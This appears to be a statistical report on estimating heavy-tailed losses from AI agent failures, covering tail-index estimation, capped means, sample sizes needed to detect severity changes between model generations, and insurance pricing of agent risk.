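The typical failure costs only about 9% more, but the expected loss per task rises by 75%. The formula gives a mean loss per failure of 1.2 × $1,000 / 0.2 = $6,000 when α is 1.2, and 1.05 × $1,000 / 0.05 = $21,000 when α is 1.05. Because the formula divides by α − 1, small changes in α have a large effect on the mean when α is close to 1.

An operator who averaged real losses would probably rank the two agents in the wrong order. In a sample of 100 losses from each agent, the average would typically be about $4,000 for the old agent and $5,500 for the successor. Multiplying by the failure rates gives $40 and $28 per task, so the successor looks 30% safer even though it is more dangerous. Typical samples would need more than a million losses from each agent to give the right order.

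These averages are too low because most samples miss the rare losses that account for much of the true mean. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, which make up 46% of the old agent's total. A few samples contain a huge loss and overshoot by a wide margin, so the sample mean is right on average over many repetitions, but an operator has only one sample. As samples grow, the shortfall shrinks, but the chance that the average is below the true mean approaches 1/α, which is 83% for the old agent and 95% for the successor.

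### Looking at the tail on a plot

Analysts usually start with a log-log plot. For each amount, they plot the share of losses that exceed it, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line with a slope of −α.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that fitting a line by least squares and reading off its slope can give substantially wrong estimates. They also warn that the fit doesn't show whether the data follow a power law, meaning any tail that behaves like the Pareto's. The points at the far right matter most for the mean, but each is based on only a handful of losses. A lognormal also curves so gently that part of it can look straight.

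A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold *u*, the average amount by which the losses above *u* exceed it. For a Pareto distribution this average is *u*/(α − 1), so the plot is a rising straight line. The old agent's losses above $10,000, for example, exceed that threshold by $50,000 on average. For the exponential distribution, which has a light tail, the plot is flat.

The mean-excess plot works badly in the cases that matter most. Chen and Wang point out that it fails when the mean is infinite, because the quantity it estimates does not exist. Any real sample still produces a finite plot, so the analyst cannot see the failure from the plot itself. Both plots are good for spotting data errors and obvious bends, but neither should be used to estimate the index.

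### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator calculates α from the largest losses alone. The analyst picks a threshold, divides each loss above it by the threshold, takes logarithms, averages them and inverts the result:

estimate of α = 1 / [average of ln(loss / threshold)]

Suppose the threshold is $10,000 and four losses exceed it, at $12,000, $15,000, $30,000 and $200,000. Dividing each loss by the threshold and taking natural logarithms gives 0.18, 0.41, 1.10 and 3.00. Their average is 1.17, so the estimated tail index is 1/1.17, or about 0.85. Without the $200,000 loss it would be about 1.78. The fitted mean is finite only if the index is above 1, so including that one loss makes it infinite.

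Larger samples make the estimate of α more precise, but slowly, because its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 losses from the old agent's distribution, a typical 95% interval for α would run from 0.96 to 1.44, which corresponds to means from infinity down to about $3,300. Showing that α is above 1 would take about 140 losses for the old agent and 1,700 for the successor. If only the worst 5% of the successor's losses followed the Pareto distribution, getting 1,700 losses from the tail would take about 34,000 losses in all.

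The estimate also depends on the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, which biases the estimate, while a high one leaves too few losses. Analysts therefore draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate at every threshold, and look for a stretch where it stays level. Chen and Wang suggest starting with the largest 1–5% of the data. In their example of wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta, the plot is level at around the worst 5% and gives an index of about 0.85. Some data never produce a level stretch, which suggests that the method doesn't suit them.

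### Peaks over threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method uses a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. Its justification is a theorem that covers nearly all the continuous distributions in common use. Above a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow this curve, whatever the smaller losses look like. If *w* is the excess over the threshold, then:

P(excess > *w*) = (1 + ξ*w*/β)^(−1/ξ)

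Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is positive, it equals 1/α, so the mean is finite only if ξ is below 1. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, recommend fitting both by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed losses most probable.

The fit then supplies the part of the mean that comes from the tail. For the old agent, with a threshold of $10,000:

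1. About 6.3% of losses exceed the threshold. The losses below it contribute about $2,210 to the overall mean.
2. A perfect fit would give ξ = 0.833 and β = $8,333.
3. The mean excess is β/(1 − ξ), or $50,000, so the average loss above the threshold is $60,000.
4. The tail contributes 0.063 × $60,000, or about $3,790, which brings the total to $6,000.

If the fit had given ξ = 0.9 with the same β, the estimated mean would have been about $8,100, or 35% higher. Nobody could detect an error that small in ξ from a sample of ordinary size.

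The curve also provides a check on the threshold. Raising the threshold should change β but not ξ, so an estimate of ξ that drifts as the threshold rises suggests the threshold is still too low. Cirillo and Taleb say using the top 5% of losses seems to work well in risk management. That is reasonable with 10,000 losses, but an operator with 200 would have only ten losses from which to estimate both β and ξ.

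De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, note that tail methods also tend to overestimate how heavy the tail is when the sample is small. They corrected for this with a regression-based method, which gave more plausible results for banks.

### Testing the Pareto against the lognormal

The Hill estimator returns a tail index whether or not the tail is a power law. It would give an index of about 1.3 for the worst 5% of losses from the lognormal in the first table, even though that lognormal's tail is not a power law.

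Clauset and colleagues therefore fit the model and test it in three steps. First they try many thresholds, fit α at each by maximum likelihood, and keep the threshold where the fitted curve is closest to the data. Their measure of closeness is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. Next they simulate many data sets from the fitted power law and repeat the fitting on each. If the real data are further from their fitted curve than nearly all the simulated sets are from theirs, they reject the power law. Finally they compare how probable the data are under the power law and under rivals such as the lognormal. (Their exponent is one higher than α here, because it describes the density and not the chance of exceeding an amount.)

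A power law that passes the second step may still fit no better than a lognormal in the third, and small samples are often not enough to tell the two apart. In that case, the results should include both fitted means. For the two distributions in the first table, these would be $3,500 and $6,000, with a note that the data don't show which distribution fits better.

### Cyber losses, banks and IT projects

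Data from related fields suggest how heavy the tail of agent losses might be. Cyber losses look extremely heavy-tailed. Chen and Wang cite two studies, Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020), that estimated tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found Hill estimates below 1 for losses from 2008 to 2020 in every business sector it examined. Taken literally, these results mean that cyber losses have no finite mean.

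Banks have more systematic records. In 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, collected data on operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Eighty-nine banks reported 47,269 losses from 2001, each above €10,000. Moscadelli (2004) pooled the banks' losses and fitted a tail distribution to each of eight business lines. According to Chen and Wang, the tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two of them significantly.

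In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined what such results would mean for risk management. Cirillo and Taleb credit them with the phrase "one loss causes ruin", for the case where a single event can wipe out a bank's capital. When losses are combined, the heaviest tail dominates, so a bank's mean loss is infinite if the mean for even one business line is. The same would apply to an operator whose agents are safe at nine kinds of work but cause losses with a tail index below 1 at the tenth.

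De Fontnouvelle and colleagues took a more sceptical view of the same data. They separately analysed six banks with fairly complete records. Many of the log-log plots were straight, and some had slopes implying an infinite mean. But the capital implied by these slopes could exceed what large banks were setting aside for all their risks, and the researchers concluded that the tails were lighter than they first appeared. They could not formally reject a lognormal. They had only one year of data per bank, so their result doesn't rule out a power law either.

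Evidence also suggests that IT projects have a heavy tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022) studied cost overruns in 5,392 projects, and Chen and Wang report that the tail of such overruns can have an index of 1 or below. Large insurance losses seem somewhat less heavy-tailed. A standard document for Swiss insurers gives default indices between 1 and 2 for most major damage losses, and the mean is finite when the index is above 1.

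A fitted index can also be too low because larger losses are more likely to be recorded. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to enter a database, the recorded index is about 0.3 lower than the true one. A true index of 1.2 would then appear as 0.9, and a finite mean would look infinite. This could affect cyber data in particular, because many small cyber losses never become public.

Cyber incidents and IT overruns involve the kinds of systems that agents work on, so an index near 1 is a serious possibility for agents. But copying the 0.6 or 0.7 from cyber losses into an estimate for agents would be a mistake, because many cyber losses come from attackers who are trying to do damage, whereas the damage from an agent's accidents depends on its permissions. If a refund agent can't send more than $1,000, the tail of its losses ends at $1,000 per payment.

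### No fitted tail exists for agent losses

Nobody has published a tail index fitted to losses from AI agents. Xu and colleagues, who come closest to an insurer's model of those losses, assumed lognormal severities. Their heaviest-tailed distribution, for financial work, has a mean of about $501,000, and the largest 1% of losses make up about 20% of the total. The means are finite because the researchers assumed lognormals, which always have finite means. They checked the general scale of the losses against 31 public events, from Air Canada's chatbot dispute to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payment company. Those events weren't a random sample, and most didn't involve an agent, so fitting a tail to them would be meaningless.

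The closest data with fitted severity distributions cover wrong answers rather than damage. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked each of 21 open-weight language models 10,000 factual questions, and AI judges scored the severity of the errors on a scale that ends at 4. A stretched exponential, which has a lighter tail than any Pareto distribution, fitted the scores best for 13 models. A power law with its upper end cut off was best for four, and a plain exponential for the other four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal was the best fit for any model.

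Wang measured the tail with a slope *b*, borrowed from earthquake research, where a lower value means a heavier tail. With a separate cutoff for each model, larger models tended to have heavier tails (the rank correlation between size and *b* was −0.56 across 14 models). With one low cutoff for every model, larger models tended to have lighter tails (+0.79). Wang attributes the reversal to larger models making fewer small slips but having a higher share of fabrications among their more serious errors. That may be right, but the reversal also shows how much the choice of cutoff can affect a finding about severity.

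Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models, and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. These results are a reason to be wary of extrapolating from an agent's routine mistakes to its disasters. They don't reveal the tail index of agent losses, because a score of 4 isn't a dollar amount and a scale with a maximum can't show how the largest losses behave.

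### When losses have an upper limit

Cirillo and Taleb object to infinite means because every real loss has a limit. A bank worth $10 billion can't itself lose $15 billion, however heavy the tail of its loss distribution looks. The limit depends on whose losses count, since the damage to customers and other firms can exceed the value of the company that caused it.

The simplest way to apply a limit is to cap each loss at an amount *c* before averaging. For a Pareto distribution with α above or below 1, the capped mean is:

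capped mean = θ × [1 + (1 − (*c*/θ)^(1 − α)) / (α − 1)]

Capping changes the comparison between the two agents.

| Cap on a single loss | Old agent, expected loss per task | Successor, expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $28 | $16 |
| $1 million | $47 | $34 |
| $100 million | $55 | $49 |
| $10 billion | $58 | $60 |
| None | $60 | $105 |

The successor has the lower mean loss if losses are capped at any amount below about $2.9 billion. Half of its uncapped mean of $105 per task comes from single losses above $1 billion, which would happen about once in 400 million tasks. So the successor is more dangerous only where losses of that size are possible, as they might be for agents that trade securities or run payment systems. For an agent that books rental cars, the $105 is an artefact of a formula that sets no upper limit on losses.

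Cirillo and Taleb propose a smoother method for data that appear to have an infinite mean. They choose a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H*, then stretch each loss *Y* into a new value *Z* that has no upper limit:

*Z* = *L* − *H* × ln[(*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)]

For losses far below *H*, *Z* is almost the same as *Y*. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched values and converts the result back into dollars. The mean that comes out is finite even if the fitted α is below 1. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, call it the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data. If the fit holds from *L* upward, the formula is:

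shadow mean = *L* + (*H* − *L*) × e^*s* × *s*^α × Γ(1 − α, *s*), where *s* = αβ/*H*

The symbol Γ stands for the upper incomplete gamma function, which most statistical software can calculate.

Suppose losses start at $1,000 and the fitted index is 0.9. With an upper limit of $100 million, the shadow mean is about $21,100. Capping losses at that limit instead gives $22,600, and discarding losses above it gives $19,500. The choice of limit matters more than the choice among these methods, since raising it to $1 billion increases the shadow mean to $28,900. The shadow mean replaces an infinite mean with a finite one that depends on a judgement about the worst possible loss, which is an improvement as long as the analyst publishes the limit.

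The correction can be large. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the method to deaths in wars and found a shadow mean almost three times the sample mean at the lower thresholds. However, the method does not correct errors in α, so an analyst with only ten tail losses still has a poor estimate of α after adding a limit.

### What to report when the mean is out of reach

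*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that no amount of data can prove that a mean is infinite. An operator can still publish something useful without settling the matter. If the interval for α includes 1, an honest operator reports the range of means that fit the data and says that the range has no upper end. Several other figures are much easier to estimate.

A capped mean is the best of these options for tracking costs. Capped losses have a finite variance, so ordinary margins of error apply once the sample is reasonably large. With a cap of $1 million, about 2,700 of the old agent's losses would bring the standard error down to 10% of the capped mean. The uncapped average would typically still be 10% too low after about 130,000 losses. The operator should choose the cap before looking at the data, keep it the same from year to year, and separately list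 every loss that exceeds it.

Exceedance rates are points on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, and they need no assumption about the distribution. These are the true rates for the two agents:

| Loss above | Old agent, per million tasks | Successor, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| $10,000 | 631 | 446 |
| $100,000 | 40 | 40 |
| $1 million | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| $10 million | 0.16 | 0.32 |

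The table shows that the successor has fewer small losses and more very large ones, which a single average would not show. Estimating the rates of losses above $100,000 also takes far fewer tasks than estimating the mean. If no loss has exceeded a given amount yet, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the rate of such losses.

Quantiles are useful within the range of the data. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that for heavy tails the error in a high quantile is usually much smaller than the error in expected shortfall, which doesn't exist when the mean is infinite. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) gives a rough limit for Pareto models. With *N* observations, analysts generally can't estimate expected shortfall reliably for probabilities below some constant divided by *N*. An operator with 200 losses can make a rough estimate for the worst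 5% from ten losses, but any figure for the worst 0.1% comes from the model rather than the data.

Scenarios cover losses too rare to appear in a short record. An operator might work out what would happen, and what it would cost, if an agent deleted the production database and its backups or repeated a payment to every customer. Srivastava asks for at least one such scenario for every consequence that would be severe or irreversible. Until someone has assessed that scenario, the claim that the organisation could withstand the loss stays marked "Unresolved", even if the expected loss looks low.

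## Testing whether severity has changed between model generations

Tail indices fitted to an older agent's losses and to its successor's will almost always differ, because estimates from small samples vary even when nothing has changed. A test can show whether the difference is likely to be real, but only if it has enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, which checks for a change in either direction and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is none.

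### How many large losses a comparison needs

In a Pareto tail, the logarithms that the Hill estimator averages follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. With *k* tail losses, the average and the estimated index therefore both have a relative error of about 1/√*k*. On a logarithmic scale this gives the same variance for every α:

variance of ln(estimated α) ≈ 1/*k*

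With *k* tail losses from each generation, the difference between the two logarithms has a variance of 2/*k*. The estimated difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that to give 80% power. Solving for *k*:

*k* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / [ln(α of successor / α of old agent)]²

The table assumes that 1% of tasks end in a damaging failure and that a tenth of those failures are in the tail.

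| Change in α | Mean tail loss | Tail losses needed per generation | Tasks needed per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2.0 | Falls by two-thirds | 60 | 60,000 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | Halves | 315 | 315,000 |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | Falls by 28% | 2,450 | 2.45 million |
| 1.2 to 1.05 | Rises 3.5-fold | 880 | 880,000 |

The last row is worrying because a 3.5-fold increase in average tail loss is harder to detect than a halving. This is because the test depends on the ratio of the two indices, while the mean depends on how far each index is above 1.

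A long record for the old agent helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited data on the old agent, telling a tail index of 1.2 from one of 1.5 would take about 158 tail losses from the successor.

Many model generations are replaced before an operator can run the 315,000 tasks needed. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months, so an operator would have had to run about 4,200 tasks a day. Trout and colleagues estimate that the full cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars and 45 for aircraft. Over eight months, about 1,300 tasks a day would be enough. A large provider can easily sustain either rate, but most single operators probably can't. If the operator also waits 180 days for losses to surface, three more models could be released before the comparison is finished.

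Running the test on a small sample can be worse than not running it. With 30 tail losses per generation, the chance of detecting a change in the tail index from 1.2 to 1.5 is only about 14%. A significant result would also exaggerate the change. If the old agent's estimate is 1.2, the successor's must reach about 2.0 for the difference to be significant, which would imply that the mean loss has fallen by two-thirds when it has really halved.

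All these figures are optimistic because they assume an exact Pareto tail, a threshold chosen in advance, and independent losses. Fifty losses from one faulty update carry much less information than fifty unrelated ones.

### Are the largest losses getting larger?

Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting thicker. They argue that the worst incidents are becoming more costly because people use AI for more consequential work, even though incidents per unit of use seem to be falling. Their examples include two cases described earlier, Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 and the solar company Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google in 2025. For 2026, they cite cases about the unauthorised practice of law and a growing number of wrongful-death suits. They think the wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars because the defendants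 are wealthy and the people who died were young.

The argument is plausible, but a list of record losses is weak support for it. The largest loss tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if severity stays the same, just as the highest of 100 dice totals tends to beat the highest of ten. For a Pareto distribution, the largest of *n* losses grows roughly in proportion to *n*^(1/α). The incident index that Trout and colleagues built rose 3.77-fold from 2023 to 2025. With α = 1.2, the expected increase in the year's largest loss is:

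3.77^(1/1.2) ≈ 3.0

With α = 0.7, as in some studies of cyber losses, the typical increase would be 6.7-fold. A single year's largest loss also varies widely by chance. With α = 1.2 and no change in severity, the largest loss of 2025 has about a 19% chance of being more than ten times that of 2023, and a 21% chance of being smaller.

If severity is unchanged and incidents are independent, each incident is equally likely to be the largest, whether or not losses follow a Pareto distribution. The index roughly doubled each year, so 2025 accounts for about 56% of the incidents from 2023 to 2025. Even with no change in severity, 2025 had about a 56% chance of producing the largest loss of the three years.

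Growth in the number of incidents can't explain the whole gap between these examples, though. Wolf River's alleged loss of tens of millions of dollars is more than 10,000 times what the Air Canada case cost. Nobody has shown that the Air Canada case was the largest AI loss of 2022. If it had been, the jump would be strong evidence of rising severity. The case is famous because a tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said. Knight Capital's far larger loss came ten years earlier, so the apparent trend also depends on which automated systems count as AI. The comparison is also between an amount that a tribunal awarded and one that a plaintiff claims.

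Trout and colleagues also cite experiments in which capabilities improved faster than reliability, and they note that Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit unknown software flaws. These are good reasons to expect larger losses, but they don't measure losses.

Better evidence would come from the share of incidents above several fixed amounts. If severity hasn't changed, the share above $1 million stays the same however many incidents there are. If every loss doubled and α stayed at 1.2, the share above any high amount would be 2.3 times as large. If α fell from 1.2 to 1.05, the increase would get steeper further out:

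| Loss above | Increase in share if every loss doubles | Increase in share if α falls to 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| $100,000 | 2.3-fold | 2.0-fold |
| $1 million | 2.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| $10 million | 2.3-fold | 4.0-fold |

An analyst could also draw many random samples from the 2025 incidents, each as large as the full 2023 set, and compare the largest loss in each sample with the largest loss in 2023. This removes the effect of 2025 having more incidents. Either method needs a dollar figure for nearly every incident, the same rules for including cases in both years, and amounts from the same stage of a dispute. Public databases don't yet provide these.

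### Google's simulations of recovery times

Software companies have long tried to detect improvement in skewed data. Many track mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average time it takes to resolve an incident. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič's report for Google, used simulations to show that MTTR is poorly suited to judging trends or making decisions.

The report's data came from three companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). In the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) explains that Davidovič took a few hundred incidents from each company, split them in half and shortened every incident in one half, to simulate buying a product that really worked. He then compared the average recovery times of the two halves, and repeated this many times. In about a third of the simulations, the improved half appeared to have a longer recovery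 time. Nash, who ran a public database of software incidents, got a similar result with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies.

Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes a simulation that cut every incident's duration by 10%. The measured changes ranged from a clear worsening to an improvement much larger than 10%. Only one company, which had thousands of incidents, came close to reliably showing the 10% improvement, and even its results were sometimes wrong.

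Suppose the standard deviation of recovery times is twice their mean, and each group has 100 incidents. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 27% of the mean, so a real 10% improvement looks like a deterioration about 35% of the time. Detecting that improvement with 80% power would take about 5,700 incidents per group.

Chance can just as easily produce a false trend. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated 25 incidents a month, drawing their durations from a single power law with a mean of 15 minutes and a tail index of about 1.04. In the first 12 months, the monthly average started below 5 minutes, jumped to about 12 in month three, appeared to improve steadily until month eight and then got much worse in month 12. A manager could easily have credited a new process for the improvement, although the distribution never changed.

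Nash concludes that teams should give up mean time to recovery (MTTR) and study incidents in depth, including how many people and teams each one involved. That is good advice for learning from failures. Recovery time is also an unreliable measure of damage, because across about 7,000 incidents Nash found essentially no correlation between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. One company's average for a quarter rose sharply because of a 116-hour log update that nobody was worried about.

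But an operator still needs a number to know whether damage per task is falling. The simulations show that averaging a few hundred skewed values is a poor way to get that number, which is a narrower conclusion than Nash's. Some statistics need fewer incidents. If the recovery times in the rough calculation were lognormal, comparing their average logarithms would take about 2,300 incidents per group instead of 5,700. However, logarithms reduce the influence of the longest incidents, so this test could miss a change in the tail.

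### Have wars become less deadly?

The best-known dispute about a possible change in a heavy tail concerns war. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined, and many scholars describe the decades since the Second World War as a "long peace". Cirillo and Taleb disagreed. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), they applied extreme value theory to conflicts from 60 CE to 2015 and found no evidence of a change in how often wars start or how deadly they are.

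Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from better-documented data, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) sets out the test. The data cover 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The fitted tail index is about 0.53, so the model has no finite mean and comparing average deaths before and after 1945 would be useless. Clauset instead counted large wars, defined as the deadliest quarter, each with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

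| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset kept the dates of the 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, so that the chance of a large war never changed. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. On the same assumptions, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to become statistically significant. If there were no large wars after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

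The 62% figure counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in the record, so it doesn't measure how unusual the post-war years in particular were. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 would be about 10%. Pinker and Spagat objected that nobody should conclude there was no change without comparing the periods immediately before and after the Second World War. The same calculation with 1914–1939 as the earlier period gives about 0.3%.

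Each figure measures something different. The last is the most impressive but the least trustworthy, because it compares an unusually violent period with an unusually peaceful one, chosen after everyone had seen the data. Clauset's figure is the most cautious. For agents, the equivalent mistake would be to start the comparison just after a quarter with unusually severe failures.

Another analysis of 95 major interstate wars did find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) fits one set of parameters to battle deaths before an unknown date and another set after it. The best estimate of the date is 1950, but 1939 and 1965 are also likely. This model can use the size of every war, whereas Clauset's count uses only whether a war passed the threshold. The extra information can give the model more statistical power, but it has to assume that the chosen curve fits. The researchers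 then tried to pin down the date by tracking how often books used certain words, an idea they credit to Pinker. They acknowledge that this requires a strong assumption that the vocabulary and the battle deaths changed at the same time.

The two sides also disagree about which denominator to use, a choice that can change the trend for agents too. Clauset warns that dividing deaths by world population nearly always creates an apparent decline, because population has grown so much.

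### Designs that need fewer losses

Counting losses above a fixed amount, as Clauset did with wars, is probably the best first test for an operator. Detecting a halving in the rate takes about 46 such losses from the old agent and 23 from its successor, over the same number of tasks. If the old agent has a tail loss on 0.1% of tasks, the test requires 46,000 tasks per generation, compared with 315,000 for detecting a halved mean through α. The count doesn't separate frequency from severity, but that is fine for an operator who wants to know whether large losses per task are falling. The test assumes that losses are independent and that the threshold was set beforehand and adjusted for inflation.

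A test at a single threshold can miss a change in severity. The two agents in the earlier table of exceedance rates both had 40 losses per million tasks above $100,000, so a test at that threshold would find no difference however long it ran, even though the successor's expected loss was 75% higher. Testing at two or three thresholds reduces this risk, provided the operator corrects for the higher chance of a false alarm.

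Near misses supply many more events than actual damage does. Agent B's approval step blocks nine in ten damaging attempts, so detecting a halving in attempts would take about 9,200 tasks per generation, compared with about 92,000 for a halving in actual damage. Attempts can stand in for damage only if the same share gets through in both generations. If the approver becomes careless and starts blocking only eight in ten, damage doubles with no change in the number of attempts. Nash, who recommends studying near misses, admits that defining one may be as hard as defining recovery time. Better logging could also make an agent look more dangerous by recording more of its near misses.

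Pairing two models by running them on the same tasks keeps differences in how dangerous the tasks are from distorting the comparison. Without pairing, telling a damage rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs per model. Pairing helps more when more of the variation lies between tasks. In AgentRelBench, which gave every model the same tasks, Khurdi estimates that differences between pairs of model and task account for about 21% of the variation in damage among the held-out and Claude models, with the rest arising between repeated runs. Pairing would then reduce the 4,700 runs to about 3,700 at best. Khurdi also cites a share of 48% for overall task scores in ClawsBench, an earlier benchmark, so pairing may help more with measuring ordinary performance than with measuring damage.

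Only runs that do damage have a severity, so a paired test can compare severity only on tasks where both models do damage, and such tasks may be rare. The design is therefore much better at comparing how often the models cause losses than how large those losses are.

When records give a severity level but no dollar amount, an ordered test can check whether one generation's failures tend to fall in higher levels, even if the gaps between levels are unequal. Levels carry less information than exact amounts, so detecting a change takes more failures. If all losses above $1,000 followed a Pareto distribution, exact amounts could distinguish α = 1.2 from 1.05 with about 880 failures per generation. Recording only whether each loss exceeded $10,000 would raise that to about 1,600, and adding higher levels would help only slightly because so few losses reach them.

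Ordered tests usually assume that severity shifts in the same direction at every level. If a newer model has fewer failures at level 2, more at level 1 and a few more at level 5, the test may well indicate an improvement even if the total loss has risen, because the mild failures outnumber the severe ones.

A pooled Bayesian model uses data from other generations, operators or types of task. It treats each group's tail index as a draw from a shared distribution and moves uncertain estimates towards the overall average. Suppose past generations had an average index of 1.2, with a typical spread of about 10%, and 30 tail losses from a new AI model give an estimate of 1.5. The pooled estimate would be about 1.26, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.50 and about a 72% probability that the new index is above 1.2.

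That is more useful than reporting "not significant", and it keeps operators from overreacting to a small sample. But it assumes that the new generation resembles the old ones. If the new model really is different, for instance because it has wider permissions, pooling hides part of the change the operator wants to find. An operator using this method should show how the answer varies with the assumed spread, because a few past generations aren't enough to determine that spread.

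### Why a null result is not evidence of no change

Clauset claims only that any change after 1945 can't have been dramatic, but even that may be a little strong. With five large wars in 64 years, compared with 19 in the previous 117, an exact 95% interval for the change in rate runs from a fall of 86% to a rise of about a third. These counts are therefore consistent with large wars having become seven times rarer.

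The same happens with agents. Suppose an operator has 100 tail losses from each generation, and both estimates of α are exactly 1.2. If the old agent's index is held at 1.2, the interval for the successor's runs from 0.91 to 1.58. The successor's mean tail loss could therefore be less than half the old agent's, or it could be infinite. The operator could correctly report "no significant difference", but could not conclude from this result that the successor is no more dangerous.

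Showing that severity hasn't changed much requires a different test, in which the operator first chooses the largest acceptable change and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. To rule out a change in α as large as the one from 1.2 to 1.05, in either direction, an operator would need about 960 tail losses per generation for 80% power when the two indices are truly equal, compared with the 880 needed to detect such a change. An operator with 30 tail losses can neither detect a change of that size nor rule it out, so a null result doesn't justify raising the successor's spending limit.

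## Pricing agent errors with frequency and severity models

An insurer has to put a price on an agent's losses even when the records are too short to show whether those losses are rising or falling. Actuaries usually start with a compound model, which treats a year's claims as a random number of random amounts:

total claims = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*_*N*

Here *N* is the number of claims and each *X* is the size of one claim. If the sizes don't depend on each other or on the number of claims, the mean total is the mean number times the mean size. This is the expected-loss formula applied to a year instead of a task. The model also gives the spread around the mean. A computer can draw a number of claims, draw a size for each and add up the sizes. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the total could be in a bad year.

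### One policy, from losses to premium

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 tasks a year with the old agent from the earlier Pareto example. The agent has a damaging failure on 1% of tasks, and its losses start at $1,000 with a tail index of 1.2. The operator can expect about 100 losses a year with a mean of $6,000, or $600,000 in total.

The operator buys a policy with a $1 million limit, the point in each loss where the insurer stops paying. The limit alone lowers the mean severity from $6,000 to about $4,740. The policy also has a $10,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the operator pays first.

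| Part of each loss | Mean per loss | Expected per year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | $2,845 | $285,000 | Operator |
| From $10,000 to $1 million | $1,899 | $190,000 | Insurer |
| Above $1 million | $1,256 | $126,000 | Operator, or the people harmed if it can't pay |

Losses above $1 million would happen only about once in 40 years at this volume, but they would exceed the limit by $5 million on average.

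The premium has to cover more than the $190,000 of expected claims. If the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the standard deviation of a year's claims is about $240,000, which is larger than the mean. (Without the limit it would be infinite.) The insurer needs capital for the bad years, and the investors who supply it want a return. A textbook way to charge for this is to add a share of the standard deviation. If the insurer adds 25%, or $60,000, and needs a quarter of the premium for expenses and profit, then:

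premium = ($190,000 + $60,000) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ $333,000

Including the losses it still bears, the operator's expected cost is about $743,000 a year, compared with $600,000 uninsured. It pays the extra $143,000 to avoid large swings from year to year. That may be a good deal for a firm that could not absorb an unexpected $500,000, but the policy gives only limited help with the losses most likely to close it.

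The insurer can also lose money if its own model is wrong. If the true tail index were 1.05 and the failure rate stayed at 1%, expected claims would be $367,000, more than the whole premium. The insurer probably wouldn't notice the error soon, because telling these two indices apart takes hundreds of tail losses.

### Blending an operator's record with other people's

Few operators have enough losses to set their own price, so actuaries blend an operator's record with data from similar operators. They call the weight on the operator's own record its credibility, *Z*:

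estimate = *Z* × own experience + (1 − *Z*) × outside experience

One traditional rule gives full weight to an operator's own record if its estimate has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the truth. Meeting that standard for loss frequency takes about 1,082 losses. For a smaller record, the weight is √(losses/1,082), so 100 losses get about 30%. At that weight, if the operator's own failure rate is 1% and similar operators average 2%, the blended rate is 1.7%.

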